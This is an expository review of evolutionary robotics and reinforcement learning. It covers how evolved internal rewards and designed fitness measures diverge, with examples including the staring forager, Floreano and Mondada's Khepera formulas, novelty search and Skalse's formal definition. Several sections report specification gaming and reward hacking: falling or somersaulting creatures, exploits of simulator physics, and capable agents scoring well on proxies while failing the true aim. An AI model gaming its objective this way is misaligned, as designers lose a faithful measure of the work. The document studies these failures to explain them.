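# Evolved internal reward signals and designed fitness measures in embodied agents, and why they diverge

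## Background on fitness, reward and learned value

In evolutionary robotics, researchers use a computer version of natural selection to breed robot controllers and sometimes whole robot bodies. The robots are embodied agents, meaning they act through a body with sensors and motors, in either a physical or a simulated arena. Many also learn while they run, using reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical signal called the reward.

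An agent that both evolves and learns has two scores. The experimenter writes the fitness measure, a formula that scores a whole life or trial and so determines which agents reproduce. The agent generates its internal reward from moment to moment, and its learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to maximise that reward. The two scores can differ, so an agent can collect a great deal of reward and leave no offspring. An agent whose reward seems unrelated to the fitness measure can even achieve higher fitness than one whose reward copies the measure exactly.

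### An evolutionary run

*Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field's first two decades, describes the standard procedure. A computer generates a population of genotypes, usually at random. Each genotype is a piece of code that the computer translates into a robot's body or controller. Often the code gives the connection strengths of a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Each robot then runs in its environment for some time, and the experimenter's program computes a fitness value from what the robot did. Robots with high values become parents, and their genotypes pass to the next generation with random changes (mutation) and with code from different parents combined (crossover). The cycle repeats until it reaches a limit on the number of trials or some robot meets a set standard.

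Selection acts on only one number from each agent's life. In *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (2026), the program adds up quantities along each simulated forager's path, with one component for energy and one for coverage of the grid, and uses the final total as the reproductive score. The best score in the population climbed quickly and then levelled off after 390 to 547 generations, depending on the environment. Because only the total affects reproduction, a forager that wanders uselessly for half its life and then does very well can tie with a steady one, and neither passes on any record of which steps earned the score.

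Some experiments have no scoring formula. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated round prey and predators that gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and staying alive. An agent dies when its energy falls below zero, and can also die sooner, with a probability that rises with age and falls with energy. Its probability of reproducing rises with energy. Prey need roughly 20 to 30 units to reproduce, and predators need 240 to 260. Implicit fitness is success at surviving and reproducing in such a world. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, write that the fitness function there "is not defined anywhere" and emerges. The experimenter still shapes it by choosing how much energy food provides and how much movement uses.

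### Learning within one life

Reinforcement learning works at a much finer grain. At each time step the agent is in some state, which summarises what it senses and remembers. It takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

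r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Discounting alone creates a small difference between an agent's fitness and the discounted reward it learns to maximize. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues ran agents whose fitness was the total food eaten in a lifetime. A meal at the end of life added as much to fitness as a meal at the start, whatever discount the learner used.

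The reward reflects only the present step. To act well, the agent also has to estimate from experience how much reward will follow from a state or an action, and this estimate is the learned value. Singh and colleagues gave some of their agents a simple method for this, Q-learning, which keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, the agent moves the entry for its latest action a fraction of the way towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus γ times the highest entry for the state it has just reached. Repeated many times, this spreads value backwards from rewarding events. The square next to the food gains value first, then the square before it, until a doorway that has never yielded any reward has a high value because food lies beyond it. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random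 one to keep exploring.

### Two nested loops

Abrantes and colleagues call learning the inner loop and evolution the outer loop. When the reward itself evolves, the outer loop produces a genotype that specifies a reward, and the inner loop runs a whole life in which the agent learns a policy under that reward. The outer loop then applies the fitness measure to that life, or lets the agent breed if it can, and makes the next generation by altering the rewards of the successful agents. Selection therefore acts on the reward only indirectly, through what a particular agent did with it in the time it had.

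Searching for a good reward function takes a lot of computation, because each candidate has to be tested over a lifetime of learning. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions in one experiment, with agents that lived 10,000 or 20,000 steps. Kanagawa and Doya needed about 40 hours on a machine with a high-end graphics processor for each batch of simulations, in which the prey went through about 500 generations.

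Experiments differ in what a child inherits. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, it inherits four numbers, subject to mutation, that set how rewarding it is to eat, to move, to see prey and to see predators. It does not inherit its parent's policy, so it starts with a random neural network and has to learn its behaviour from scratch. Other methods also pass on the learned network, which Bai and colleagues class as Lamarckian, after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired. This avoids relearning but makes it harder to tell whether an agent did well because of its reward or its inherited skill.

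An outer loop can select rewards without measuring performance on any task. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolve rewards as short computer programs, which a language model rewrites, and train a new policy from scratch on each new program. A reward survives only if the policy trained on it beats a random policy on that reward and no other policy in the population scores higher on it. This selects for rewards that an agent can learn and that produce distinct behaviour. Bolouri and colleagues tested separately whether the behaviour was useful, on ten card-handling tasks that played no part in the evolution.

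### Inherited reward and learned value

Writers on this subject use "value" and "value signal" for both the internal reward, which is normally fixed at birth in these experiments, and the learned value, which begins empty or random and changes throughout life. For example, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses "value function" for what a designer specifies and an agent exploits. In reinforcement learning, that is the reward function, and the value function is the agent's own forecast of reward. Singh and colleagues warn of a similar confusion over "critic", which can mean the source of the reward or the part of the agent that learns to predict it.

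In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that a learning agent needs at least one innate evaluator. If learning is to improve behaviour, something must evaluate the changes it makes. If the agent learned that evaluator too, another evaluator would have had to guide that learning, and so on without end. Abrantes and colleagues recount that in the 1991 experiment that produced the first evolved evaluators, each agent was born with an evaluation network that stayed fixed while it trained the network that chose actions.

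Learned value and innate reward respond differently when circumstances change. Singh and colleagues cite a finding from animal psychology that a stimulus an animal has learned to like because it predicts food stops being rewarding unless food keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without being paired with food. Similarly, if food stops appearing behind the doorway, an artificial learning agent's value for the doorway falls. But if the agent's genotype makes doorways rewarding in themselves, experience cannot lower that reward, and only selection over later generations can.

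### From the designer's aim to behaviour

The quantities form a chain:

designer's aim → fitness measure → internal reward → learned value → behaviour

The designer's aim is what the experimenter wants the agent to do, whether or not any formula captures it. A fault can occur at each arrow, and the faults have different names and remedies.

A fitness measure is misspecified when its formula does not capture what the experimenter wanted. If an experimenter wants a robot that gathers food but scores it by how often its jaw closes, robots that snap at the air will take over the population. Scoring well on the written measure while doing badly at the intended task is called reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the formula is usually a reward, but the same problem occurs when evolution selects on a bad fitness measure.

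The arrow from fitness measure to internal reward is harder to judge. A fitness-based reward matches the fitness measure by construction, but evolved rewards generally do not. An agent's sensors supply information all through its life, but *Learning and evolution* points out that this information shows only very indirectly how well the agent is doing. Evolution may turn some of it into a reinforcement signal that stands in for fitness. Heylighen, borrowing a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls such stand-ins vicarious selectors: an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, and so avoids the poison that would otherwise have selected against it. Batali and Grundy require only that the innate evaluation correlate somewhat with fitness. The evaluators that evolved in their simulations contained systematic distortions, which often made the agents' behaviour more adaptive.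 A mismatch between fitness measure and reward is therefore no proof of a fault. It becomes misspecification when an experimenter writes the reward by hand and the reward fails to express the aim.

Learned value diverges from reward when the agent predicts reward badly. Its life may be too short for its estimates to settle, or its senses too poor to tell two situations apart. Its predictions may also be accurate only in the training arena. Suppose food always lay beside a lamp while the agent was learning, and the experimenter then switches learning off and moves the food. The agent will still travel expertly to the lamp. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in the old conditions. The inherited reward can also cause it, if the world changes after selection has shaped the signal.

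Finally, behaviour can depart from learned value because of random exploration or a slipping wheel. These are ordinary execution errors and have little to do with what the agent is trying to maximise.

### The staring forager

In a hypothetical example, a designer wants a robot that gathers food and measures its fitness by the number of pellets it eats in a life of 10,000 steps. The robot always rolls forward and sees only what is straight ahead, so on an open floor it reaches and eats any pellet it keeps in view. Over many generations on that floor, the robots evolve a reward of 0.1 for every step with food in view. Eating itself earns no reward, yet robots that learn from this signal eat well. In most of Kanagawa and Doya's runs, predators evolved a similar signal, a positive reward for merely seeing prey, which is their food.

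Now the experimenter puts a glass case with a pellet inside it in the arena. On the open floor, the robot sees a pellet for 20 steps, eats it, and searches for another 30 steps before the next one comes into view. With γ at 0.99, the discounted return from this routine is about 4.6, counted from the moment a pellet appears. If the robot stays at the glass, it collects a reward of 0.1 on every step, for a discounted return of 10. The robot correctly learns that staying at the glass has the higher return, so it stays there. Once it has found the case it eats nothing more, whereas a robot that kept to the open floor would eat 200 pellets in its lifetime.

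The fitness measure is sound here, since it counts what the designer cares about. The learned value accurately predicts reward, and the behaviour follows from it. The problem is a mismatch between the fitness measure, which counts eating, and the internal reward, which is given for seeing. The two agreed on the open floor and diverged only when the glass was added, so this is also a case of goal misgeneralisation. If the designer had written the same reward by hand, most people would call the staring reward hacking. Better learning would not help, because a quicker learner would just reach the glass sooner.

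Selection might help if the glass stayed, because agents that stare would leave few offspring. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of this kind, in which agents improve themselves using an evaluator with the wrong target, while natural selection acts on what really happens to them. Measured performance rises as behaviour settles on the wrong target, and agents that try more variants of themselves settle on it faster. Natural selection can correct the population, but it may take a long time.

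### Differences that raise fitness and differences that lower it

A reward does not have to copy the fitness measure. Singh and colleagues found examples of rewards that differ from fitness and still raise it, as well as some that lower it.

In a foraging test by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid of corridors, and its fitness was the number of worms it ate. The agent could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. With the fitness-based reward, which came only from eating, agents got stuck and ate about 1 worm on average. Agents that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward found gave a little weight to eating and most of its weight to doing things the agent had not done recently, which did not count toward fitness. Agents with this reward ate about 409 worms. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward as the one that gives a particular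 learner the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness measure.

In another test by Singh and colleagues, the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. The best reward favoured the moment when a box was half-open. It beat every fitness-based reward in the search, although opening boxes earned no fitness in itself. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not take the time to eat. Both kinds of reward departed from the fitness measure by encouraging agents to play with boxes, and Singh and colleagues could tell the helpful ones from the harmful ones only by simulating the agents' lives and counting the food they ate.

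## How designed fitness measures miss what the designer wants

Many evolved robots have no internal reward. Their genotype fixes every connection in the controller, the controller doesn't change while the robot runs, and the fitness measure is the only score in the experiment. If such a robot does the wrong thing, learning cannot be the cause. Either the fitness measure fails to capture the designer's aim, or it does capture it but doesn't guide evolution toward behavior that achieves it.

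Both faults are possible because a fitness measure has two uses, and a formula can be perfect for one and bad for the other. The measure ranks finished robots, and the top-ranked robot should be the one the designer would have chosen. It also guides the search, so small gains in score should add up to the behaviour the designer wants.

### From prescribed behaviour to scored outcomes

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys the fitness formulas that researchers had used, mostly with real robots, and sorts them into seven classes by how much the designer must know about the solution beforehand. The class that requires the most knowledge compares the robot's responses with a recorded set of correct ones, often from a human trainer. Such a set rarely exists for a complex task, and a designer who could produce one could probably write the controller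 directly.

Behavioural fitness functions, which score how the robot acts, need somewhat less knowledge. To evolve obstacle avoidance, for example, a designer might reward the robot for turning whenever a front sensor detects something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that the robots then evolve to turn when their front sensors fire, which is a more specific skill than avoiding obstacles. The function rewards turning even in a corner where turning is a poor way out.

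Aggregate fitness functions score only what the robot has achieved by the end. In a foraging task, the program counts the objects in the nest, regardless of how they got there. Evolution can therefore find a method nobody thought of, but robots with random controllers will almost certainly all score zero.

Most designers compromise by using a tailored fitness function, which mixes the two approaches. It might give points for reaching a lamp by any route and more points for time spent facing it. Even scoring the robot by its final distance from the lamp assumes that nearer is better, which can be false in a building full of walls. Designers still work this way, as in the 2026 grid-foraging score, which has energy and coverage components. Nelson and colleagues found that behavioural and tailored functions were by far the largest group, and that designers arrived at them by trial and error.

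Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, place fitness measures along three axes, which together they call fitness space:

- A functional measure scores the workings of the controller, such as the rhythm of the signals it sends to a leg. A behavioural measure scores the effect, such as the distance walked.
- An external measure needs information that the robot cannot sense, such as its exact distance from a wall. An internal measure uses only the robot's own sensors and motors.
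- An explicit measure has many components that spell out what the designer wants. An implicit measure has few.

Nelson and colleagues call a fitness formula "behavioural" if it prescribes how the robot should act. Floreano and Urzelai use the word in almost the opposite sense, for a formula that lets the controller find its own way of producing an effect.

Each kind of measure has drawbacks. A functional measure produces a close match to the intended motion, but its score does not change if a wheel wears down and the robot starts to veer. A behavioural measure accounts for the worn wheel, but the robot may end up crawling when the designer wanted it to walk. External measures are easy to compute in a simulation but require cameras or tracking equipment in a laboratory. With explicit measures, the designer must weigh the components against one another, and each added component makes the search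 more likely to get stuck.

Floreano and Urzelai illustrate this with two imaginary scores for a legged robot:

f₁ = 2a + bd

f₂ = c + d

Here a measures how well the rhythm of the leg controller matches a preset pattern, b is the distance covered, c is the activity of the motors, and d is high when the robot's belly is off the floor. The score f₁ may produce an efficient gait, but only the one the designer had in mind, and it requires equipment to measure distance. The score f₂ requires no equipment beyond the robot itself, but a robot can score well on it by moving on the spot.

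### One formula, worked through

In Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, the aim was a robot that explores while avoiding obstacles. All the evolution took place on a real robot called Khepera, which is 55 mm across and has two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors. It ran in a ring-shaped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. At each step, the program computed

V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

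and the robot's fitness was the average over a life of 80 steps. All three variables run from 0 to 1:

- V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn.
- Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. It is 0 when the wheels turn together and 1 when one runs full ahead and the other full astern.
- i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, so it rises as the robot nears a wall.

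The table gives fitness scores for four robots. The sensor readings are made up for the example, and a reading of 0.2 represents the middle of the corridor. Khepera's top speed is 80 mm/s.

| Robot | V | Δv | i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight at 48 mm/s | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spins on the spot at 44% of full speed | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
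| Creeps along a wall at 2 mm/s | 0.025 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.005 |

The middle factor, 1 − √Δv, penalizes spinning. A full-speed spin scores zero, and a slower one scores at most 0.12 in this corridor. The square root makes the penalty rise steeply at first, so a difference of only 0.04 between the wheel speeds lowers the score by a fifth. V penalizes creeping, and 1 − i penalizes hugging the wall. The creeping robot in the table scores low on both of these factors.

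Multiplying the factors matters as much as choosing them, because a robot that fails completely on one factor then scores zero overall. If the formula averaged the three factors instead, a robot that never moved would score 0.6 in the middle of the corridor, because it would get full marks for straightness and good marks for keeping clear of walls. The straight driver would score only 0.8.

Both cheats appeared early in the real runs. Floreano and Mondada report that in the first generations, the best robots moved straight at about 2 mm/s and most of the others rotated on the spot. Spinning at moderate speed scores higher than creeping forward, so those robots were presumably spinning at nearly full speed or sitting close to a wall. By about the 50th generation, the best robots were driving smooth laps without touching the walls.

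Evolution also determined which way the robots drove and how fast, neither of which the formula specified. Khepera is round and can drive equally well in either direction, but every run produced robots that led with the side carrying six of the eight sensors. Robots that led with the other side got stuck in corners they could not detect. The best robots also never went faster than 48 mm/s, although V rewards speed. The controller updated only every 300 ms, so at full speed a robot would have travelled 24 mm between updates, and the corridor left it only a few centimetres to spare.

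The formula served its purpose partly because of the corridor's shape. It doesn't measure exploration, so a robot in a large empty hall could get most of the score by driving in one wide circle for its whole life. In a narrow, ring-shaped corridor, the only way to drive fast, fairly straight and clear of the walls is to do laps.

### Recharging without a score for it

For the main experiment in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada then removed the straightness factor, leaving a score of V(1 − i) at each step. This meant a robot could do reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the arena.

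The arena was a 40 by 45 cm box with a lamp in one corner and a patch of floor painted black beneath it. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the black patch refilled it at once. A life ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps. The program summed the score over all the steps the robot spent off the patch during its life and divided the total by 150.

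The formula has no term for the battery or the patch. But after 240 generations and ten days of running, the best robot drove around the arena at nearly full speed, returned to the patch when it had about five steps of charge left, and stayed only long enough to turn round. It avoided the patch when Floreano and Mondada started it with a full battery, and drove straight there when they started it with an almost empty one.

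The division by 150 explains why this behaviour raised fitness. A robot that never recharged had 50 steps in which to score, so it could not get above 0.33 even with a perfect score on each. A robot that recharged twice had 150 steps, and Floreano and Mondada put the highest fitness achievable in practice at about 0.7. A robot scored nothing while it sat on the patch. They describe finding the charger and returning to it in time as sub-goals that the robot created for itself. This is fair in that the formula did not reward recharging, but the designers had built part of their aim into the environment, where recharging gave the robot more time to score.

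The robots did not learn to reach the patch regularly when Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in the arena from the start. When they instead added the obstacles after the robots were already recharging, the experiment took almost 1,000 hours of running, and even the best robots could reach the patch from only a few starting positions.

### No gradient at the start

Selection works only when robots' scores differ. If every robot in the first generation scores zero, the program picks parents at random and the population drifts. Evolutionary roboticists call this the bootstrap problem, and Nelson and colleagues call robots with no detectable ability at the task sub-minimally competent. Suppose a few objects are scattered around a large arena and the score is the number that reach the nest. To score, a robot with a random controller would have to find an object, pick it up, carry it to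 the nest and let go of it, all by luck. A robot that can find objects but not carry them gets the same zero as one that drives into a wall, even though it is much closer to success.

Floreano and Urzelai used a sparse fitness measure in a task where a robot had to drive over a switch area to turn on a lamp, then cross the arena and wait beneath the lamp. The robot earned a point for every step it spent under the lamp with the light on, and nothing for any earlier part of the sequence. Robots evolved to do the task when the genotype gave each neuron a rule for adjusting its connections during life, but fitness stayed at zero when the genotype gave each neuron a single fixed strength for all its incoming connections. The same measure can therefore be too sparse for robots with one genetic encoding and adequate for robots with another.

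Nelson and colleagues describe several ways to supply the missing differences in score. In functional incremental evolution, the designer scores a simple skill first and changes the scoring formula once the robots have mastered it. In environmental incremental evolution, the formula stays the same and the arena gets harder, as in Floreano and Mondada's attempt with obstacles. In competitive evolution, robots compete in the same arena, so the task gets harder as their opponents improve. Designers can also start with a tailored score and switch to an aggregate one once some robots succeed occasionally.

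All of these methods except the competitive one require the designer to know something about how the task is solved, which an outcome score was meant to make unnecessary. The designer has to decide which skills come first and when to move on, and Nelson and colleagues doubt that designers can always do this for hard tasks. They also note that researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so the literature probably makes bootstrapping look easier than it is.

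### Gradients that lead away from the goal

Sometimes fitness scores differ between individuals, but selecting the higher-scoring ones leads the population to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and compare them to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer tries to pull free, so the wearer first has to push inwards to get out.

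The main example is a simulated robot in a maze. It has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show the rough direction of the goal, and its fitness is a constant minus its distance from the goal when time runs out. This measure ranks finished robots correctly, because a robot standing on the goal gets the highest possible score. But the mazes contain dead ends that stop close to the goal, with a wall in between. Suppose the constant is 300, a dead end stops 40 units from the goal, and the halfway point of the real route is 150 units from the goal. A robot stuck in the dead end scores 260 and a robot at the halfway point scores 150, so the stuck robot has more offspring.

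Lehman and Stanley compared this measure with novelty search, an algorithm that ignores the goal and rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it ends up. Its novelty is

ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where d₁ to dₖ measure how far that place is from the k nearest end points of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of past robots that were unusual in their time. (In the maze, each d is a squared distance.) Once many robots have finished in the same dead end, finishing there earns almost nothing, and selection favours robots that finish somewhere else. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

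They ran each method 40 times on each of two mazes, with the same underlying algorithm, and added a control in which every robot received a random score:

| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robot trials on average, while the distance measure needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, the distance measure did no better than random scores. Although it correctly defined reaching the goal, it gave evolution no useful guidance on how to get there.

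Lehman and Stanley also tested how much the result depends on the set-up. When they removed two outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space and reach endless new places that had nothing to do with the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the distance measure in 2. Changing the description of behaviour also affected the result. When they described each robot only by its fitness score, so that all robots at the same distance from the goal counted as alike, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. A designer who uses novelty search therefore still has to choose which differences in behaviour count. End position was a good choice here because the task was to reach a position.

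Designers may still be able to use objectives to solve deceptive problems. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports doing so by splitting the objective into parts and using lexicase selection, which picks each parent by comparing candidates on one part at a time, in random order. A robot that is best at one part can then become a parent even if its total score is poor. This suggests that much of the problem comes from using a single number to score a robot's whole life.

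### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The bootstrap problem and deception leave the designer with robots that score badly. In other cases the score rises, but the highest-scoring robot is useless. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases from the researchers involved.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to carry the fall further. Falling turns height into speed, and the test was short enough that a single fall could earn a high score. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

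Peter Krcah, building on that work, tried to evolve jumping creatures and first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but others produced tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a tower cannot raise by standing still. Some of the new scores implied jumps almost ten times as high. Krcah watched these creatures and found that they were heavy heads on long thin poles. They scored well without jumping, by tipping over head first so that the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

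Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that calculated movement in small time steps. To save computing time, it used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few cells. During these longer steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with force, and this free energy let the robots vibrate across the floor. Scoring movement was reasonable, but the score relied on physics that the simulator did not provide. In response, the researchers raised the minimum body size, changed how the simulator set its time steps and increased the damping at the ground.

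In another experiment, Ecarlat and colleagues evolved controllers for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Some controllers instead struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart, so that the gripper held the box firmly and could carry it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the aim, since it defeated a test of what the arm could do without grasping but would be useful to an engineer with a broken gripper.

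The fitness measures that failed for Sims and Krcah both scored an outcome and left the method open. That freedom is the main attraction of outcome scores, and it also allows a tower to score well by falling over. Prescribing the behaviour more closely would have ruled out the tower, but it risks producing robots that go through the prescribed motions to no purpose, like Floreano and Urzelai's dancer.

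These accounts show that such exploits happen and describe in some detail how, but they cannot show how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and picked the best from 90 submissions. They do say that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It concerns two reward functions, one expressing what the designer truly wants and the other a proxy for it. Write J₁(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

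J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The proxy and true rewards are an unhackable pair if no switch between policies does this.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it is unhackable. The kitchen is worth no more than either counted room, so if the proxy ranks one outcome above another, the kitchen's value can make the two equal but can't reverse their order.

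That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, a policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both measures. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy, which excludes the kitchen, and 1.9 on the true measure. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though it is worse on the true measure.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only in the trivial cases where it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or where one of the two rewards scores all policies equally. This still holds if the robot may use only policies that score well on the proxy. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. An evolutionary run tries only a finite number of controllers, so such a proxy exists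 for each run, but the designer would have to find it without knowing which controllers will appear.

Under this definition, a single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if no search would ever find it. Floreano and Mondada's two formulas are a hackable pair if the three-factor score is the true aim and V(1 − i) is the proxy. With the figures used earlier, a full-speed spin scores 0.8 on the proxy and 0 on the true measure, while the straight driver scores 0.48 on both. Yet the robots that evolved under V(1 − i) mostly drove in long, nearly straight lines, because they had to get back to the charger. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and leave open when a hackable proxy might still be safe enough in practice.

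*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test, under which a proxy can contain many reversals and still be acceptable. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy. In the paper's driving example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, but optimising it produces a policy that does worse than a typical human driver.

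*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on the looser test. It proves that the best policy under its repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as the base policy, so the repaired reward is not hackable by that test. The strict definition allows no such guarantee, except in the trivial cases. A simple hand-built controller would be a natural base policy for an evolved robot. Floreano and Mondada compared their robots with a controller that wired sensors directly to motors, which got stuck when it met an obstacle head-on, while the evolved robots did not.

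### Better optimisers and the same flawed score

A flawed measure can look sound while agents are too weak to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in four reinforcement learning environments with deliberately misspecified rewards. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often scored higher on the reward they were given and lower on the true reward. In some cases, agents past a certain level of capability switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply.

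Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in 5 of the 9 settings that Pan and colleagues tried. They also describe a 2021 experiment in Half-Cheetah, a standard test where a two-legged simulated body learns to run. Better optimisation produced cartwheeling instead of running, and it beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Pan and colleagues studied learning within a lifetime, so their result applies to evolution only by analogy. More generations, larger populations and more flexible bodies make evolution a stronger optimiser. Krcah's pole creatures are consistent with that result, but Krcah did not vary the strength of the search while keeping the fitness measure fixed.

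Most recorded cases, such as the simulated tower that falls over, have done little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes them as typically benign. It also cites research that deliberately limits how hard an agent optimises a flawed objective. Sims and most of the researchers who sent in anecdotes in effect did the opposite. They let evolution optimise as hard as it could, looked at the results, and then rewrote the fitness measure.

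## How evolution builds an internal evaluator

A learning agent needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. In the best-known early model of learning within evolution (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987), the experimenters' program provided this.

*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes a model in which each individual is a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million ways of setting them works. A gene can fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it open. The individual then gets 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and the fewer it needs, the higher its fitness. An individual with twelve connections fixed correctly and eight open needs 256 guesses on average, while one with sixteen fixed correctly and four open needs 16. Selection can therefore favor individuals with more connections fixed correctly, and it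 eventually produced some with all 20 correct, which it never did without learning.

In the Baldwin effect, proposed by the psychologist James Mark Baldwin in 1896, learning keeps individuals alive long enough for selection to produce the same behaviour as an instinct. But as Batali and Grundy point out, Hinton and Nowlan's program determined when a learner had reached the solution and should stop. Animals and free-running robots receive no such signal, so their evaluator must have another source.

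### An inherited evaluation network

The first evolved evaluators came from the 1991 experiment that Ackley and Littman (1992) describe in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a single number, and the action network turns the same input into a move. The genotype sets all the weights of the evaluation network, which never change during life, and the starting weights of the action network, which do. The method, called evolutionary reinforcement learning, works as follows:

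1. At birth, the agent builds both networks from its genotype.
2. At each time step t, the evaluation network computes a number Eₜ from the current input.
3. The agent subtracts the previous number to get a reinforcement signal, Rₜ = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁. (A newborn has no previous number, so it goes straight to step 5.)
4. If the signal is positive, the learning rule makes the action network more likely to repeat its last move in the situation where it made it. If the signal is negative, the rule makes that move less likely.
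5. The action network chooses the next move, and the agent returns to step 2.

Suppose an agent's input for a plant to the north is 0.67 when the plant is three cells away and 0.83 when it is two cells away. If the evaluation network multiplies this input by 0.6 and uses no other input, a step north raises the evaluation from 0.40 to 0.50. The signal is +0.10, and the agent becomes more likely to approach plants. With a weight of −0.6, the signal would be −0.10, and the agent would learn to avoid its food. The learning rule cannot correct this, because the agent has no other standard to learn from.

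The signal here is the change in evaluation, so an agent receives no reward for staying in a highly rated place. The agent also does not learn values. This rule credits only the last move, whereas Q-learning passes credit back along a chain of moves. If an agent has to walk away from a plant to get around a wall, it receives a negative signal for the first step of the detour, unless the evaluation network happens to rate the gap in the wall highly.

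The agents live on a grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and no formula scores them. They need energy to survive and reproduce. An agent reproduces either by copying its own genotype with mutations or by combining it with a neighbour's. Ackley and Littman published few of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world with their own settings. Their grid is 100 by 100 cells, and an agent sees up to four cells in each of four directions. A full energy store lasts about 333 moves, and one plant refills it. Each carnivore attack or collision with a wall takes a tenth of the agent's full health. Carnivores can't see an agent in a tree.

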